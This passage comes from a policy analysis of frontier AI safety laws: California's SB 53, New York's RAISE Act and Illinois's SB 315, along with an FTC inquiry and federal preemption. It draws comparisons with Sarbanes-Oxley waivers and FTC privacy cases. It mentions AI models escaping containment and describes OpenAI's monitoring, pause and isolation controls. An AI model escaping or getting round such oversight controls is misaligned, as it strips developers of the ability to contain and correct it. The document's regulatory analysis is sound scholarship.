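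The legislature chose this gap when it adopted the late amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed. In July 2025, before those amendments, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave "theft of sensitive technical details" as an example of something companies would have to report. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* later listed the weaker duty to report hacking among the law's main problems. A narrower duty spares the state from sorting through minor security alerts, but the theft of a frontier model's complete weights is more serious than that.

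New York's act won't close the gap, because it copied California's definition. The June 2025 version of the bill would probably have covered both the theft and the attack.

#### What Senator Wiener said

Soon after the attack became public, Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, calling it "meaningful and impactful", but that the work wasn't finished because AI was changing so fast. By September he was comparing it less favorably with SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed. He told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", because that bill had several ways for the state to become involved. He also said "we were right, and the critics were wrong", referring to people who had called the bill's concerns science fiction.

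His two positions are compatible, since SB 53 can be useful and still miss this attack. The outside audits in SB 1047 might have found weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, but no one can know whether they would have prevented the attack. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attack became public because its victim noticed it and OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, OpenAI could have decided that no report was due, and nobody outside the company would have known to question the decision.

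### How OpenAI tightened its rules

The highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical, covers the most dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model at that level until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

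On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached this level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It said the changes were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the attack.

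OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described rules that were already in place or on their way:

- Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It had previously covered only some of them.
- If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
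- Code that models write runs in stronger isolation, with more barriers between risky work and the internet.
- OpenAI is reducing "standing privileges", meaning access rights that people or programs hold permanently.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company under pressure might later want to relax safeguards that so visibly delay training and increase computing needs.

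Model weights got less attention. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) listed weight protection and encryption among the added controls for Astra. Reducing permanent access rights could also make it harder for an insider to copy weights. But OpenAI's August post is about containing models. It doesn't discuss executives or say whether someone senior can overrule the teams that are supposed to pause a suspicious job.

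On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. Later that month, the company again paused training of its most advanced models and held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

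OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the fullest account of the new system. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. During research, frontier models train without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A model must then pass one review before staff can use it widely and another before release. These rules address the summer's failures because both the attack and the earlier escapes happened before any release.

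### Was anything loosened?

OpenAI's promise required it to halt development only until it had "specified" suitable standards. In August, it continued some of Astra's training and evaluation while it was still moving other work to more secure systems. OpenAI said it had defined stronger requirements and allowed only work that met them to continue. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI kept its promise even though it had not finished moving work to more secure systems. However, OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

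The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed OpenAI in its latest index as one of four companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, KQED reported in July. The index came out before the August changes, so it is not evidence of whether the rewrite loosened the rules further.

OpenAI also reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the company denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. Spreading the work across existing teams might bring expertise closer to the models, or it might leave nobody with the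 standing to object.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework, so outsiders can't yet compare the old rules with the new ones. OpenAI's announcements since August add safeguards, and none openly withdraws one. But they describe the changes selectively, so a promise that OpenAI plans to drop could go unmentioned until the new text appears.

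### Did the new framework appear within 30 days?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a modified framework with a justification within 30 days of the August announcement. It probably didn't have to, because the document it designates for SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework it is rewriting.

There is little sign that it changed the Frontier Governance Framework either. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, compared versions of the framework's page from 11 and 19 August and found that the only difference was a new list of suggested articles. This is weak evidence, because the service tracked the web page, not the framework document, and the second version dates from only a day after the announcement.

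California could argue that the August rules were a material modification of OpenAI's framework. A written rule about when staff must pause a training job fits the act's broad definition of a framework. On this view, OpenAI had until 17 September at the latest to publish a modified framework. Its August blog post described the changes and gave reasons for them, but the post was not the framework itself. If anything in the November account was new when it appeared, the deadline for publishing that change would be 18 December.

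The argument would require a strained reading of the act, and pursuing it might be unwise. A company shouldn't have to finish a legal document before it can fix a security hole, and SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from doing more than it promised in its framework. Penalising OpenAI for tightening its rules would also encourage other companies to describe fewer of their safeguards in public.

An OpenAI executive who later found a change such as the 30-minute rule inconvenient could suspend it without a public explanation, unless the Frontier Governance Framework contained the same rule.

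The eventual rewrite of the Preparedness Framework might also have legal effects. OpenAI's binding Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on deployment decisions. If OpenAI changes that appendix, California would have a better argument that the company has modified the binding framework and must publish its reasons.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

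The incidents also prompted an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer.

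Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news of the subpoenas for Axios. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same person said the agency planned to make top executives testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

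The request for marketing materials points to the FTC's power over deceptive practices. Federal law treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. SB 53's false-statement clause overlaps with this rule whenever a developer misdescribes its safety measures to customers. OpenAI conceded in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If it had earlier told customers that it monitored all such runs, both the FTC and California might have a case.

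The two rules differ in some details. An honest mistake is no defence against the FTC, whereas SB 53 excuses statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. But SB 53 doesn't require that a consumer was misled. If Larkfield falsely announced that two officers approve every copy of its unreleased weights, California could sue even if no customer cared. The FTC would have to explain why the claim affected anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription. That would be easier if the false claim were about the security of users' own data.

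General assurances are hard to prosecute under either rule. In September, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", which is too vague to disprove. In its August post, however, OpenAI specified which training runs it monitors and how quickly staff must act, so it can't lawfully claim to follow those rules after it has stopped.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has said nothing false. It must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In July it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers, so such an injury might be hard to establish.

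The FTC's remedies could restrain an executive more than SB 53's. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years, requires a security programme with outside assessments, and carries penalties if the company breaks it. It can also bring a case against executives personally. An order it finalised in 2023, over a data breach at the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, bound the chief executive even if he moved to another business. If an order required two people to approve every copy of the weights, Larkfield's chief executive could no longer remove that rule by editing the framework.

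The FTC would first have to prove a violation or persuade the company to settle. If the chief executive changed the rule before copying the weights, and Larkfield stopped advertising the old rule, the FTC would have little basis for a deception claim.

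## Earlier laws that made companies disclose changes to their own rules

If Larkfield's chief executive amends the two-officer rule before she copies the weights, the main remaining restraint on her is that the company must publish the change. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show how well that works. Two other parts of US law have longer records. Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to disclose when they change their ethics rules for top executives or excuse an executive from them. The FTC treats a published privacy policy as a promise, and since 2004 it has also objected to some of the ways companies change their policies.

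### Enron's waivers

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a code of conduct that barred employees from profiting personally from a business that dealt with Enron. The chief executive could waive the ban after deciding that an arrangement would not harm the company. A U.S. Senate investigation found that the board approved three such waivers in 1999 and 2000 for the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who wanted to run private funds that traded with Enron. The funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

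A board vote would be the best restraint on Larkfield's chief executive, but it restrained nobody at Enron. Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, asked the board to vote on waiving the company's code, although its rules did not require a vote. The directors approved the first waiver in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a share split and a new corporate jet. Two directors later told the Senate that the board had "applied" the code rather than "waived" it, although all three presentations had explicitly asked for a waiver.

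### What section 406 requires

Congress did not ban deals like Fastow's, but Section 406 requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, to explain why. It also calls for "immediate disclosure" of any change to the code or waiver of it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, wrote detailed requirements in 2003 and extended the rule to chief executives. The SEC defined a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. If an executive officer learns of such a departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time, that counts as an "implicit waiver". The company must describe the waiver, name the officer who received it and give the date. For an amendment, it only has to describe the change. The SEC left the contents of the code largely to each company,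 much as SB 53 does with frameworks.

Companies can file the disclosure on the SEC's *Form 8-K*, which they use for important news between regular reports, or post it on their websites if they have announced that they will. "Immediate" disclosure at first meant within five business days and now means within four for either method. Stock exchanges add their own conditions. According to Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018), a waiver for an executive needs approval from the board or a board committee, and the stricter version of the rules requires the full board's approval and a published reason.

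Under a four-day rule, Larkfield would have to announce its amendment within about a week, while the copy still existed, instead of within a month.

### One waiver in five years

Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics* (2010), tested whether section 406 led companies to disclose waivers. They picked 200 companies at random and found one waiver disclosed under the section in five years.

That might have meant that boards had stopped excusing executives from the rules. To find out, Rodrigues and Stegemoller compared the insider deals that companies must report each year under a separate regulation with the companies' ethics codes and waiver disclosures. In 33 instances a company appeared to have violated section 406. In another 70 it avoided a violation only because its code had become so weak that it no longer forbade the kind of deal Fastow had made.

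Rodrigues and Stegemoller also counted every waiver that companies filed with the SEC in the six years after the act, and found 36. Share prices generally did not react to the waivers, so the researchers concluded that companies used them to disclose only harmless information.

The figure of 36 undercounts waivers because it leaves out those that companies disclosed only on their websites. Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* reported that most waivers appeared there, but it too reported that waivers were rare.

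An earlier count suggests that companies changed their rules much more often than they admitted exceptions to them. Rodrigues (2009), in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, went through the Form 8-K filings on ethics codes from the first half of 2007 and found 56 amendments and four waivers. Three of the waivers relaxed limits on when insiders could trade or give away shares, and the fourth concerned a private plane that some officers partly owned. She called them all "routine, innocuous, and mundane". Her count doesn't show how many of the amendments weakened a code, and some may have made one stricter.

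### Did the law cause the weak codes?

A company that has to publish exceptions to its rules has a reason to write rules that need fewer. Rodrigues quoted a legal training handbook that advised, "the less frequently a [c]ompany needs to grant waivers, the better". The handbook also warned against drafting a code solely to reduce waivers.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne wrote in *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (Truth on the Market, 2010) that he had predicted this effect, but that *Placebo Ethics* did not prove it, because the codes might have been just as weak before 2002. Rodrigues herself cited the scholar Joshua Newberg, who thought companies had changed their codes only modestly in response to the law. Manne also rejected the suggestion that a weak code might itself be illegal, since he knew of no court or SEC ruling to that effect.

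Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, questioned what the 70 instances show. He argued that a sensible code needs to ban deals between a company and its executives only if they are unfair or the executive hides them. Many codes let independent directors approve the rest, so some of the 70 may have been ordinary deals that the codes allowed.

But when codes of that kind allow a deal once the directors have approved it, it is unclear whether their approval is a waiver. A committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC in 2002 that a company does not waive its code when it interprets the code and decides that nobody has broken it. Langevoort pointed out that the SEC did not address this in its final rule, and that lawyers soon adopted the narrow reading of "waiver". By 2010 he knew of no high-profile case that challenged it. On that reading, even Fastow's arrangements, the law's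 best-known target, might not have needed disclosure, because Enron's code provided for approval.

The AI acts have a similar gap. If Larkfield's framework requires two approvals "unless the chief executive decides otherwise", she can use that exception every week, and Larkfield has no change to publish. If the framework allows no exceptions, excusing her from the rule is a breach, and publishing the fact wouldn't cure it, because the acts contain no separate rule on waivers. In that respect they are stricter than section 406, which lets a company excuse anyone as long as it discloses the waiver. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex with an argument like the bar committee's, that the rule, properly read, had never applied.

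### Evidence that codes help

Later research is more favorable to section 406, though it addresses a different question. Ahluwalia and colleagues (2018), in *Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers*, compared companies that had written a specific code for their finance chiefs with companies that had not. They measured the quality of financial reporting by restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published, and concluded that adopting a code improved reporting quality. The sample was 176 large companies, of which 67 had such a code in 2005 and 77 at a later check, according to *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (2016).

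In a follow-up, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Being Ethical Pay for Firms?*, three of the same researchers and a new colleague found that companies with a tailored code also had higher market valuations and paid lower audit fees than companies of similar size in the same industry. Comparing similar companies strengthens the finding, but well-run companies may be more likely to write a good code. Duong, Fasan and Gotti describe the earlier evidence on whether ethics codes restrain managers as mixed, with some studies finding that the codes were window-dressing.

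None of this tests whether publishing a waiver deters anyone. If a tailored code improves a company's conduct, that is a reason to make AI developers write detailed frameworks, as New York does, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a chief executive wants to change one.

*Placebo Ethics* comes closer, because the 103 deals it identified went ahead even though the companies had to report them to shareholders within about a year. The prospect of later publicity was not enough to deter those deals. Company filings can't show how many other deals executives dropped because they feared disclosure, and Rodrigues accepted that section 406 might have led boards to refuse waivers they would once have granted freely. The evidence is therefore compatible with some deterrence, but it gives little reason to expect much.

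### Privacy policies as promises

US companies have often published privacy policies voluntarily. The FTC can treat breaking one as deception, because a company that promises to keep customers' data private and then sells it has misled them. The FTC doesn't need a law that sets a privacy standard, because the company has set one itself. SB 53's duty to comply similarly holds AI developers to rules they wrote themselves.

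A company could try to avoid being held to its published policy by changing the policy first. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, promised customers that it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information. This information included parents' names, addresses and phone numbers and their children's ages. In June 2003 the company posted a new policy that allowed sharing and applied it to information collected under the old one.

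The FTC called the resulting 2004 case its first over a material change to a privacy policy. It accused Gateway of deception for breaking its promise not to share the data. It separately charged Gateway with unfairness for collecting the data under one set of terms and then applying different terms to it without sufficient notice (FTC, 2004).

Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the unfairness theory, and the FTC's final order bound only Gateway. The order barred the company from sharing information collected before 20 June 2003, the date of the new policy, unless the customer expressly agreed. Gateway could apply the new terms to data it collected later. It also had to give up the $4,600 it had earned from renting customers' data.

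The FTC also charged that Gateway's promise to notify customers of changes to its policy was false. A regulator could thus enforce a company's published procedure for changing its rules. That supports reading SB 53 to make a framework's amendment procedure binding, although the FTC was applying a different law.

#### The effect on drafting

It is not well established how much the case changed the way companies write privacy policies. Lawyers noticed it, and FindLaw's *Website Privacy Policies* advised website operators to take note of it too. But drafters could draw two quite different lessons from it. A careful company might ask customers before it changes the terms. Another might reserve broad rights from the start and promise no notice of changes, so that it never has to apply a new policy to old data.

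Twenty years later, the FTC repeated the warning in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), which cautioned companies that wanted customer data for AI training against quietly rewriting their terms. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reported that the agency cited Gateway as an example. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described the warning as late, pointing to a policy update Google had made in July 2023. This suggests that companies were still tempted to change their terms after the Gateway case, but it doesn't show how many resisted.

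### How the AI acts compare

| | Section 406 | FTC privacy cases | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Four business days after a change or waiver | None fixed, but consent must come before new terms apply to old data | 30 days after a material change |
| Naming the executive | Yes for a waiver, no for an amendment | No | No |
| Limit on the change itself | None, though exchange rules require board-level approval of waivers | New terms don't reach old data without consent | None, unless the framework sets one |
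| Detection | Yearly reports of insider deals, and SEC reviews of filings | Customers' complaints and FTC investigations | Mostly employees |

The AI acts could easily require developers to name the executive. Larkfield could currently write in its justification that "the company" needed faster approvals, without mentioning that the chief executive had proposed the change and was the first to use it. With a name, directors and staff would know whom to question. Still, section 406 has required names since 2003, and *Placebo Ethics* found companies avoiding the disclosure altogether.

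Only the Gateway rule limits what a company can do with a change it has properly announced. If the same rule applied to model weights, looser access rules would cover only models whose training began after Larkfield published the change. The chief executive could rewrite the framework that morning, but the model she wanted would stay under the two-officer rule. Such a law would need to let companies tighten security on existing models immediately, and perhaps let someone independent approve other urgent changes.

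The justification for the rule applies less well to model weights. Gateway's customers had given it their information because of a promise, and each could decide whether to release the company from that promise. Larkfield made its model's weights itself, and most of the people a stolen model might harm are strangers who have never read the framework. A legislature that wanted to require consent would have to choose someone, such as a state office, to give it on the public's behalf, and that would turn a disclosure law into a licensing law.

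### Where the comparison fails

Section 406 was written for investors, who can sell their shares or sue if a board lets an executive enrich himself. A change to the rules on model weights may not affect a developer's profits, or may even raise them by speeding up research. If investors barely reacted to ethics waivers, which concern their own money, they are unlikely to punish a developer for loosening its access rules. But engineers at AI companies, who are hard to replace, may care more about such rules than Enron's accountants cared about the company's code of ethics.

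The securities rules under section 406 only require a company to disclose departures from its ethics code, whereas under the AI acts a developer can be fined for ignoring its framework. *Placebo Ethics* is therefore a poor guide to whether executives will break a clear rule that stays in place. It is more useful for predicting how companies will draft and amend their rules, and the vagueness of current AI frameworks is at least consistent with its findings.

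The two regimes may overlap for some developers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Reinforcing Ethics and Oversight in Corporate Governance* (2025) confirms that the duty to disclose implicit waivers still applies. The SEC's definition of an ethics code includes standards that promote compliance with the law. If the chief executive of a public company ordered staff to break its framework, she would be ordering a breach of SB 53 and arguably departing from the ethics code. If the company learned of this and did nothing, it might have to publish her name within four business days. This argument is untested, covers only the listed company's most senior officers, and no longer applies if she amends the framework first.

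The greatest difference is that breaches would be harder to detect under SB 53. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could find waivers that companies had failed to disclose because a second rule made companies report the same deals regardless of their ethics codes. Nobody could run the same check on SB 53, because there is no public record of who has copied a model's weights. Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed abolishing the waiver rule and making companies immediately disclose any deal with their three top executives, even if the code allowed it. The equivalent for AI developers would be a duty to report, confidentially, every copy of unreleased weights made on an executive's sole authority. Larkfield's chief executive could not avoid that duty by editing the framework, though she could still try to hide the copy.

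## Federal preemption, Illinois's SB 315 and California's ASSURE Act

Making developers report every copy of their unreleased weights would take a new law, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI development. That could leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable. Illinois, by contrast, has copied the two acts and added yearly outside audits. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

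Larkfield's chief executive benefits from three gaps in the current acts. She can break a rule without anyone noticing, disclose a change after she has made her copy, or rewrite the rule so that the copy is legal. Most of the new measures address the first gap.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Gap it would narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Draft | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Undetected breach |
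| Senate draft, September 2026 | Draft | Overrides state AI laws | Freedom to rewrite |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Outline | Leaves states free to go further | Undetected breach |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | None | Undetected breach |
| California AB 1 | Bill | Strengthens SB 53 | Undetected breach, and perhaps some freedom to rewrite |

### The executive order of December 2025

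President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a conflict with the Constitution, so an executive order alone can't cancel a state law.

The order therefore works indirectly. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made part of a state's federal broadband money depend on having no laws on the list. Once the department had made the list, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

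The list was due by 11 March 2026, and the order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had still not published its review, so companies could not tell which other laws the government might challenge.

Colorado's law concerns discrimination by automated systems. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The government argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it "compels discrimination". That argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination.

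xAI's own complaint is easier to adapt. It also claimed that the Colorado law burdens interstate commerce and is unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A developer could make both claims about SB 53, since it applies to models that people use nationwide and doesn't define "material". The commerce claim has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farms in other states. As for vagueness, a developer would have to argue that it can't understand a duty to follow rules it wrote itself.

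By May, a court order had paused enforcement of the Colorado law. State legislators had also introduced a replacement that would remove mandatory bias audits and delay the start to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Colorado's legislators thus moved to weaken the law before any court had ruled on its validity. California looks less likely to do the same, because its Attorney General is sponsoring tougher AI bills. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

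### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could displace both acts directly, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals have combined limits on state AI laws with federal safety rules.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models". States could not pass new laws of this kind or enforce existing ones.

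That wording would almost certainly cover SB 53's rules on unreleased weights and internal use. The act's whistleblower chapter might survive as employment law, and a state could still enforce its general laws against deception.

In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and make laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic undergo audits twice a year. If those audits covered access to weights, Larkfield's chief executive would be more likely to be caught ignoring her own framework than under SB 53. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected.

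Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited Reuters. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions against harming others. It would limit a company's freedom to rewrite its framework, because a company that replaced a good access rule with a careless one could break the law even while following the new framework. New York's bill of June 2025 had a similar effect. The power to block a model would matter less at Larkfield, where the chief executive wants a copy for herself and does not need to release anything.

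The third proposal would leave the state laws in place. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Outside checks would help expose breaches that might otherwise go undetected. Beyer was still seeking comments on the text, so the details could change considerably.

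No federal preemption measure had become law by early December, and neither had Illinois's SB 315 or California's ASSURE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has "actively opposed" state rules on frontier AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have so far remained in place despite that opposition.

### Where SB 53 gives way by its own terms

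AGORA's copy of SB 53 has three clauses that defer to the federal government. Under the first, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This changes little, because the Constitution already has that effect, but the words "to the extent" would help California argue that a federal law on one subject leaves the rest of SB 53 in force.

The second clause lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead. This avoids duplicate reports but does not affect how a company guards its model weights.

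The third is the exception for conflicting federal contracts, which Larkfield's chief executive might try to invoke. Unlike the others, it doesn't require Congress to act, because a federal agency and a company can sign a contract on their own. If they agreed that only a federal official could approve transfers of a particular model's weights, Larkfield couldn't also promise that two of its own officers would make the final decision. The contract would displace the two-officer rule for that model, and if the contract was secret, the public might never learn of the change. An ordinary confidentiality term would have much less effect, since SB 53 already allows redactions for national security.

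### The First Amendment objection

The executive order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure requirements, so a First Amendment challenge is probably the most serious constitutional threat to them.

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech. Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would help a developer bring a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it took a similar view of a law that made online services assess whether their products might expose children to harmful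 material, objecting that the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by requiring it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Experts disagree about whether a chatbot could help someone kill more than 50 people, and a company that considers the idea fanciful may not want to publish a document that treats it as a serious possibility.

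California's best reply starts with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Larkfield's rule that two officers approve each copy is a fact about how the company works. SB 53 also doesn't dictate what a developer thinks about a risk, since the developer can write that it does very little to address it. The two Ninth Circuit cases involved companies' judgments about other people's speech, whereas SB 53's clause on weights concerns who can copy a file.

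I would not expect every part of the act to fare equally well in court.

The clause on weights seems fairly unlikely to be struck down. The requirement to publish risk summaries is more vulnerable because the summaries contain predictions. The requirement to justify a material modification falls somewhere in between, because a company's reason for a decision is a fact, but explaining it may require the company to defend a view about safety. Even if a court struck down some of the publishing duties, the duty to comply with the published rules would probably survive, because that duty governs what a company's staff do.

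The closest test is a lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. In December 2025, xAI sued to block it. A district court refused to suspend the law during the case, and the appeal was pending in the Ninth Circuit when Jenner & Block wrote about it in spring 2026. If California wins, the decision should help it defend disclosures about access rules. It would help less with risk assessments, because they involve much more opinion than a description of training data.

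### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act makes large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The act otherwise closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier acts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

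Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If Larkfield's chief executive copied the weights in 2027, Illinois would therefore not require an audit of that year.

The auditor checks a company against its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended".

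Suppose Larkfield's chief executive ignores the two-officer rule in March 2028 and makes a copy that nobody approved. An auditor who compares the access logs with the approval records should find it. She could hide the copy by altering the logs, but she would need help from staff, any of whom could report her. The audit narrows the first gap considerably, but a yearly audit might not find the copy until many months after she made it.

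If she amends the framework before copying the weights, the same auditor will find that Larkfield complied. The audit may still be useful, because the auditor will need a dated record of changes to establish which rule applied on which day. That record would make it harder to backdate an amendment, or to loosen a rule for three weeks and then quietly restore it.

SB 315 doesn't seem to do much about late disclosure. The shared template lets a company publish a material change after making it. Davis Wright Tremaine names audits, stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports and a ban on local AI rules as the most notable Illinois additions to the template. It does not list advance notice of changes.

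Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. If Larkfield violated all three acts twice, once through the unapproved copy and once through the false assurance to its customer, the combined maximum would be $10 million, or 0.05% of its annual revenue.

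Outside Illinois, the audit may matter more than the fines. If a developer uses one framework in every state, the auditor would in effect be testing the document that also binds it in California and New York. If the auditor found a breach, California's Attorney General could subpoena the report, which would be far better evidence than a rumour from a former employee.

Developers must report incidents to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Particle News, which also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Both companies had reason to support it, because they already publish detailed safety documents and a law that makes rivals pay for audits too removes a competitive disadvantage.

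### The audits California dropped

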